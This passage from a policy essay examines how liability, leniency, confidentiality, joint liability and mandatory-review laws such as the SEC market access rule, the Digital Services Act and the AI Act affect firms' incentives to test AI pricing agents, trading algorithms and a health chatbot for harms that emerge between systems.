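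A company can also keep doing research but choose studies that are likely to reassure. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor finds explicit plans to do this in the same documents. These plans are a public example of the kind of choice made by the firm that prefers a test which misses half of all dangers.

These documents concern one company, and the clampdown began years before any verdict, so bad publicity may have mattered more than the threat of damages. The CNBC article also contrasts Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have invested heavily in studying their models' effects. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, so lawsuits evidently don't stop every company from publishing such findings. But the estimate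 covers signs from any cause, which makes it much less dangerous in court than an estimate of what OpenAI's product caused.

### Leniency and rewards

Competition authorities have long offered immunity to cartel members who confess. In the UK, the first company to report a cartel that the CMA isn't already investigating pays no fine. Employees who cooperate escape prosecution, and directors who cooperate escape disqualification. The company must admit its role, stop taking part, hand over everything relevant and cooperate throughout, and it must not have coerced anyone into joining. The CMA received nearly 250 applications in twelve years, and cases involving them led to more than £355 million in penalties, according to the CMA's *Cartels* (2025).

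The rules published in October 2025 explicitly cover competitors that exchange confidential pricing information through the provider of a shared algorithm. Suppose a retailer discovers that its software vendor has been passing such information between its clients. If the retailer keeps quiet and the CMA finds out, it will pay a £10 million fine and £8 million in damages to customers. If it reports first, it avoids the fine but still pays the damages. It therefore gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 8/18, or 44%. It may well keep quiet if it shares the vendor with one loyal rival, but if it shares the vendor with thirty clients, it has to worry that one of them will report first.

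Damages are an obstacle to disclosure. Cooley's *First Mover Advantage* treats private claims as a risk equal to fines, and victims can rely on the CMA's decision when they sue. US law reduces this obstacle by letting a successful leniency applicant pay single rather than triple damages if it also helps the claimants.

Leniency is of little use for most emergent effects. It applies only to agreements and concerted practices whose object is to restrict competition, so two retailers whose separate agents merely react to each other have nothing to confess. It also relies on the fear that an accomplice will confess first. The health company and the fund have no accomplices, and only their own staff could report them.

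Rewards can encourage those people to come forward. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, while the SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But these rewards are for reporting lawbreaking, so an analyst who discovers that the chatbot delays care can't claim one merely because managers ignored the result. Rewards also give a firm a reason to let fewer people see its research, much as Meta did after the Haugen leak. Those shut out may include the engineers who could have fixed the problem.

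### Protecting the test

The law can also stop claimants from using a firm's own tests against it, as US lending law has done since 1996. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can withhold the results from regulators and rejected applicants, provided it corrects any likely violation the test finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, but not analysis of existing loan files.

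By analogy, a retailer's simulation and the health company's follow-up of its users would qualify, but a review of stored conversations wouldn't. The condition that a firm correct violations is sensible because it denies protection to one that finds a problem and doesn't fix it.

Confidentiality disadvantages people who have already suffered harm. A patient whose claim depends on the study can't get it, and the company may be the only one able to produce another. The lending rule also discourages disclosure, because a lender that publishes its results loses the protection. The rule encourages firms to investigate by letting them keep their findings private.

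A narrower protection would harm patients less. If the company acted promptly on the study's result, a court could let a patient use the study to prove what the chatbot did, but not to prove that the company knew about the danger or deserved punitive damages. This would remove much of the fear of testing under a knowledge standard, but it would change very little under strict liability, where the company mainly fears proof of causation.

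Confidential reporting at least lets someone outside the company learn the result. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mistakes. It removes their names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar system would suit pricing agents, since an authority could compare reports from several retailers without telling any of them how the others' agents behave. EU law already requires reports of some serious AI incidents.

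But the chatbot's users would learn nothing from a confidential report unless the regulator acted on it. Pilots also have a stronger personal stake in preventing the next crash than a company has in preventing its chatbot from harming strangers. The report must also stay confidential when a claimant demands documents, or the company's lawyers will advise against sending it.

### Making silence expensive

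Courts could instead draw an adverse inference from silence, presuming that a company that shows no test result would have found the worst possible one. In the subscription example, a silent company would be treated as doing €30 of harm per user, whether or not it had tested. Every company with a better result would publish it, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. A company that tested and published would lose €15 per user on average instead of €30, so the test would be worth €15 per user, more than twice its value under voluntary disclosure.

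The presumption gets this result by being unfair to companies that had a good reason not to test. A company that doesn't test does €15 of harm on average but pays for €30, and a small one that can't afford a study might close. Courts could limit the presumption to tests that were worth their cost, but they would then have to judge what a test would have shown, which is as hard as it is in negligence.

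The standard would also have to cover firms that test and hide the result. If a firm could satisfy the court by showing any test, it would run several and submit the most favorable result. A retailer can run a pricing simulation fourteen times in an afternoon, so the court would need a record of every run, ideally one the retailer started before it knew the first result.

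## Effects that arise between several firms' systems, and direct duties to look for them

Even a retailer that runs its pricing simulation fourteen times and keeps every result has tested its agent only against copies of itself or guesses at its competitors' agents. The price in the town depends on what those competitors' agents actually do. If the retailer has nine competitors, each using one of four language models in one of five setups, there are almost 7 million possible mixes of agents, compared with 20 possibilities for a single competitor. Any mix the retailer tests may also be out of date within weeks, because vendors keep updating their models.

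All four standards weaken as a result. People at a firm can hardly intend, or knowingly risk, an outcome that depends on systems they have never seen. If a claimant alleges negligence, the firm can answer that no reasonable firm could have run the right test. That answer is no defense under strict liability, but the claimant still has to show that this firm's system caused a harm that several systems produced together.

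### Several causes of one harm

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If two petrol stations' agents keep prices high, and either station could have brought them down by competing, each station caused the whole overcharge. In a town with ten stations, one station competing may have little effect on prices, so each can say, perhaps truthfully, that motorists would have overpaid anyway.

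Older cases offer a partial answer. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with other fires and burned a man's property. Minnesota's supreme court accepted that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor, even if the other fires would have done the damage alone. The Restatement applies the same idea to small contributions, using the example of three people who separately lean on a car parked at the edge of a cliff and send it over. Any two would have been enough, but all three count as causes.

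But the people leaning on the car were careless, whereas a retailer whose agent charges a lawful price has done nothing wrong. Treating the retailer as a cause therefore doesn't make it liable.

### Ten firms and one test

Shared harm also weakens the incentive to test, even if courts get causation right. Suppose ten firms each supply patients with an AI assistant that books appointments at the same busy clinics. As in the clinic experiment with separate agents, the assistants together often fail to find room for an urgent patient, and the expected harm is €100,000. Testing all ten assistants together would cost €20,000 and avert that harm, after allowing for the cost of any fix.

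If courts make each firm pay a tenth of the damages, a firm that buys the test spends €20,000 to save itself €10,000. So none of them buys it, although together they would be €80,000 better off if one did.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible firms, which can usually recover the others' shares afterwards. If all ten can pay, each still bears €10,000 and still doesn't test. The rule matters when some of them can't pay. If six are bankrupt, the other four bear €25,000 each, so any of them would buy the test if it were sure that the other three wouldn't.

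Each firm would prefer that another paid for the test, though. Suppose the four can't talk to each other and each decides at random, testing just often enough that the others have nothing to gain by changing their own odds. A firm is indifferent between testing and not testing when there is an 80% chance that none of the other three tests, because the test costs 80% of €25,000. The chance that none of the four tests is then 74%.

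US antitrust law concentrates the burden more, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a firm which pays the whole judgment can't recover anything from the others. This gives a rich firm that expects to be the one sued a good reason to test, but it further weakens the other nine firms' reason to do so, since they won't have to reimburse the firm that pays.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If several people produce something together and nobody can observe how hard each one worked, no way of dividing the whole output among them gives everyone enough reason to work, because someone who works harder bears all the extra effort but gets only a share of the extra output. Holmström's solution is to let the members' shares total less than the output. If the output falls short of a target, every member pays a penalty to someone outside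 the team.

This would make each of the ten firms liable for the whole €100,000, or €1 million in all. A firm would then save €100,000 by testing if no other firm did. Each might still wait for another to test, but by the same calculation as before, the chance that nobody tests would be about 17%, rather than a certainty.

The drawback is that firms would pay ten times the harm whenever a reasonable test missed it. Some would go bankrupt, and others would stop offering assistants that do more good than harm. Victims also shouldn't receive all the money, since people who collect ten times their loss have less reason to avoid being harmed.

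If a court excused any firm that had tested, as negligence law does, all ten would test, and between them they would spend €200,000 to prevent €100,000 of harm. When only one firm needs to run a test, the law has to decide which one.

### Testing together

The ten firms could split the cost at €2,000 each. But three firms could also cover it at about €6,700 each and still gain more than they paid, so every firm has a reason to wait for three others to do it. The clinics could end the waiting by refusing calls from any assistant whose maker hadn't joined.

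This could work for the assistants because none of their makers profits when an urgent patient waits. The petrol retailers do profit from high prices, and a joint test could help them keep prices high, as a published test could.

The CMA regards information as competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence another firm's strategy. A pricing agent's instructions clearly fit that description. Using an outside tester doesn't remove the legal risk, because an exchange through a third party can also be illegal under UK law. Under US guidance in place until 2023, an exchange of price data was usually safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old and at least five firms contributed. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance, partly because old data can be useful to pricing algorithms in ways it wasn't to people.

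A careful tester could accept the agents as sealed programs and tell each retailer only whether the group's prices stayed below a limit. But a retailer could keep submitting agents until it found the one that charges the most and still passes, so the tester would have to limit the number of attempts.

The firms also can't agree with each other on the repair without legal risk. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that doctors who had agreed on maximum fees were fixing prices. Retailers that failed a joint test and promised each other to charge less would risk the same ruling. Each would have to change its agent independently, or someone with authority over all of them would have to order the change.

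### Somebody who can see the whole market

For financial markets, the exchange is an obvious candidate. EU law already requires exchanges to give members facilities for testing their algorithms, and to make members certify that they have tested them. An exchange sees every order, so it can notice patterns that no single trader could. But it doesn't see the contracts its members hold elsewhere, so it would miss the reason for the investment fund's loss-making trades.

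Online marketplaces can see their sellers' prices, but earning a commission gives them little reason to police those prices. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, each seller takes in 69.4 a round at the competitive price and 70.2 at the monopoly price, because higher prices almost exactly make up for lost sales. A marketplace with a 15% commission would earn 10.4 per seller at the competitive price and 10.5 at the monopoly price, assuming the commission itself didn't change the prices. It might still intervene if it worried about losing shoppers to another site.

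Whoever takes on the task may not need access to the agents. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the outside program that reduced collusion worked from public market outcomes. It opened a case when those outcomes looked like coordination, and it could impose only the penalties listed in its published rules. Half of the pairings it monitored combined different models. But the market was simulated and the form of collusion was known, and a real authority wouldn't know the firms' costs as well as the program did.

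Regulators have the data for petrol, at least. German stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority since 2013, and Assad, Clark and colleagues used those reports to study pricing software. No single station could have done that study from its own records.

The UK's market investigations offer another route because they need no proof of a common understanding. The CMA asks whether some feature of a market harms competition and, if so, orders changes. It can also compel firms to provide information, so it might obtain what it needs to run both petrol stations' agents against each other, which the stations couldn't safely arrange between themselves. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023.

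The best precedent is a two-year investigation of the British cement industry, in which the CMA's predecessor found in January 2014 that producers were coordinating. The regulator ordered the largest producer to sell a plant, delayed the publication of industry data and banned the general letters in which producers announced price increases. All three remedies made coordination harder without requiring anyone to determine what the managers had been thinking.

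Since nobody has broken the law, the CMA can't fine the firms for the coordination itself. A retailer therefore has less to fear from its own test results than it would under a knowledge standard, but it also has little reason to produce them. Two years is also a long time when a retailer can replace its agent in an afternoon. An order would have to cover how agents may respond to one another, because one that named a particular model would soon be out of date.

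The CMA says it is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that a CMA discussion paper on AI agents identifies a risk of collusion between them. The law firm sees the discussion paper as a possible first step towards a market investigation, but doesn't expect immediate enforcement.

### Laws that order a firm to look

A law can also require a firm to investigate even if no one has been harmed. It then matters much less that the firm would pay only a share of the damages, or that victims couldn't prove causation. The firm weighs the cost of investigating against the penalty for not doing so and the chance that a regulator notices.

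Several such laws exist, mostly in finance and for large online platforms.

| Law | Who must look | For what | How often | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US market access rule (15c3-5) | Brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue | Mistaken orders, orders above credit or capital limits, breaches of trading rules | Checks on orders before they go out; a review at least once a year | The chief executive; examiners on inspection |
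| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms and exchange members that trade by algorithm | Unintended behaviour, disorderly trading, signs of manipulation | Before launch and after major changes; a review every year | Senior managers; regulators on request |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Systemic risks, such as those to health, children and elections | Every year, and before launching features likely to affect those risks critically | The European Commission and outside auditors; later, the public |
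| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Throughout use | The system's provider and the national authority, if a risk or serious incident appears |

### Knight Capital

The American rule makes brokers responsible because other traders reach the market through them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires a broker to keep its checks under its "direct and exclusive control", though narrow exceptions let it share some of them with another broker. It can't leave the checks to the customer placing the orders.

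The rule failed its first big test. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician at Knight, a large brokerage, updated the software that sent its orders to the market but missed one of eight servers. The old program on that server included a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading opened on August 1, 2012, the function started sending orders and had no working check for when to stop. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades within 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight's trades also moved the prices of 37 shares by more than 10%, so other investors paid too much or too little.

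Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as warnings.

Knight carried out reviews under the rule, but its compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't ask what would happen if the order software went wrong. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The chief executive was then supposed to certify that Knight complied with the rule, but he certified only that it had "processes" for complying. According to the SEC, this was a drafting error that he didn't notice.

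The SEC didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to disrupt the market or had been reckless about it. It found that Knight had been breaking the rule since it first applied in July 2011, so it could have brought the case a year before the accident, but it acted only afterwards. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule.

The Knight case is evidence that financial incentives are not enough, because Knight bore the $460 million loss itself and still hadn't checked what its software could do. But it also shows that a required review achieves little when the reviewers only look for controls that already exist.

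Cases like this can't show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because regulators write orders about failures. Inspections provide some evidence, which suggests that the old problems persist. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the body that supervises US brokers, still lists firms that set limits too high to stop anything, rely on a vendor's tools without understanding them, never review completed trades for manipulation, or don't document their annual review.

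That last review is the most likely to catch the investment fund. Even so, the broker sees the fund's orders but not its benchmark contracts, and if the fund splits its orders between brokers, none of them sees the whole pattern.

### European trading rules

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a search for emergent effects. Under a 2017 regulation, a firm must test its trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Each year the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Another provision requires it to monitor its trades automatically for signs of manipulation, whether or not anyone at the firm intended it.

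If these rules applied to the fund, this surveillance should have picked up its trades around the benchmark. But the rules cover investment firms and members of exchanges, so a fund that trades through a broker may fall outside them. They also don't require a firm to test its algorithm against its competitors' algorithms, which is the test needed to find effects between firms.

Such controls partly worked at Citigroup in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell across Europe. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million, partly under the UK's version of the EU rules. Because the trader mistyped, the case is better evidence of how well firms stop obvious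 mistakes than of whether they notice behaviour that a program has learned on its own.

### Systemic risks on large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the only one of the four laws that expressly requires firms to look for risks to society as a whole. Article 34 requires large platforms to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Article 37 requires them to undergo a yearly outside audit at their own expense.

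The TikTok case is the clearest evidence that this can prevent harm. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't assessed beforehand whether the scheme might be addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and later made a binding commitment to keep it out of the EU. The Commission didn't have to show that the scheme had addicted any teenagers or that anyone at TikTok intended it to.

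The public learns much less, and later. Platforms completed the first assessments in 2023 but didn't publish them until November 2024, and they may leave confidential parts out of the published versions.

Under amendments to the AI Act published on EUR-Lex, which took effect in July 2026, these assessments are now also the first step in checking whether AI built into such a platform complies with the Act. The amendments allow authorities to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which gives platforms a little more reason to be candid.

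None of this affects the health company, whose 2 million users are far below the threshold, or the petrol retailers, whose stations are not platforms.

### What the AI Act asks of deployers

The AI Act's duties on deployers were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies some reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, though few chatbots go unchanged for long.

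Pricing and trading agents aren't on the list. The health chatbot probably counts as high-risk if the law treats it as a medical device that needs outside approval. The company would then be its provider if it sells the chatbot under its own name, and a clinic that uses it would be a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the clinic to keep the system's logs for at least six months, monitor how it works "on the basis of the instructions for use" and have competent people oversee it. If the clinic has reason to think normal use may create a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. But the provider writes the instructions. If they cover checking the chatbot's answers but not what patients do next, the clinic can follow them fully and never find the delays.

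The duty to report has a similar gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused it, or probably did. It normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. For the health chatbot, each delay has only a one-in-nine chance of being the chatbot's fault. The company could consider all 900 delays one by one and never find a case it had to report, although it caused 100 of them. (For medical devices, separate rules cover most incident reports anyway.)

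Higher prices don't count as serious incidents. The list that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces covers death, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

The amendments remove one obstacle, as deployers may now use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. They state that this doesn't oblige anyone to look. The main duties haven't begun, so there is no evidence yet of whether they work.

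### The paperwork objection

Critics of such duties say that firms will produce documents instead of finding risks. Knight's list of controls supports this criticism, as does Japan's nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that this regulation encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts despite formal compliance. In July 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found under the DSA that the shopping platform Temu had based its risk assessment on general industry information rather than on information about its own marketplace.

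The AI Act may encourage more of this. Some deployers, such as public bodies and banks that score borrowers, will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The July amendments require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for this, with an automated tool to make the assessment simpler. A deployer could then use an AI system to fill in the questionnaire.

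A duty can require a result as well as a description, so that a reviewer must report what happened to a test order and can't just list the controls. FINRA recommends that brokers check whether their automatic blocks really stop an order, test them on cases such as a large order in a rarely traded share, and record why they kept each limit. Kierans and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers document the trade-offs they made and their reasons.

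Records also let a regulator check what a firm reports, which is unusually easy with AI agents. An inspector with a copy of a pricing agent can repeat the retailer's simulation in an afternoon, while nobody can rerun a nuclear accident. If a false report saves a firm €20,000 and the inspector repeats one test in twenty, a penalty above €400,000 makes lying unprofitable. The inspector needs the same version of the model, so the law would also have to stop vendors from retiring it too soon.

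An inspector who collects agents from every station in a town can repeat each station's own test and also run the agents against one another, without showing any retailer what its competitors use.
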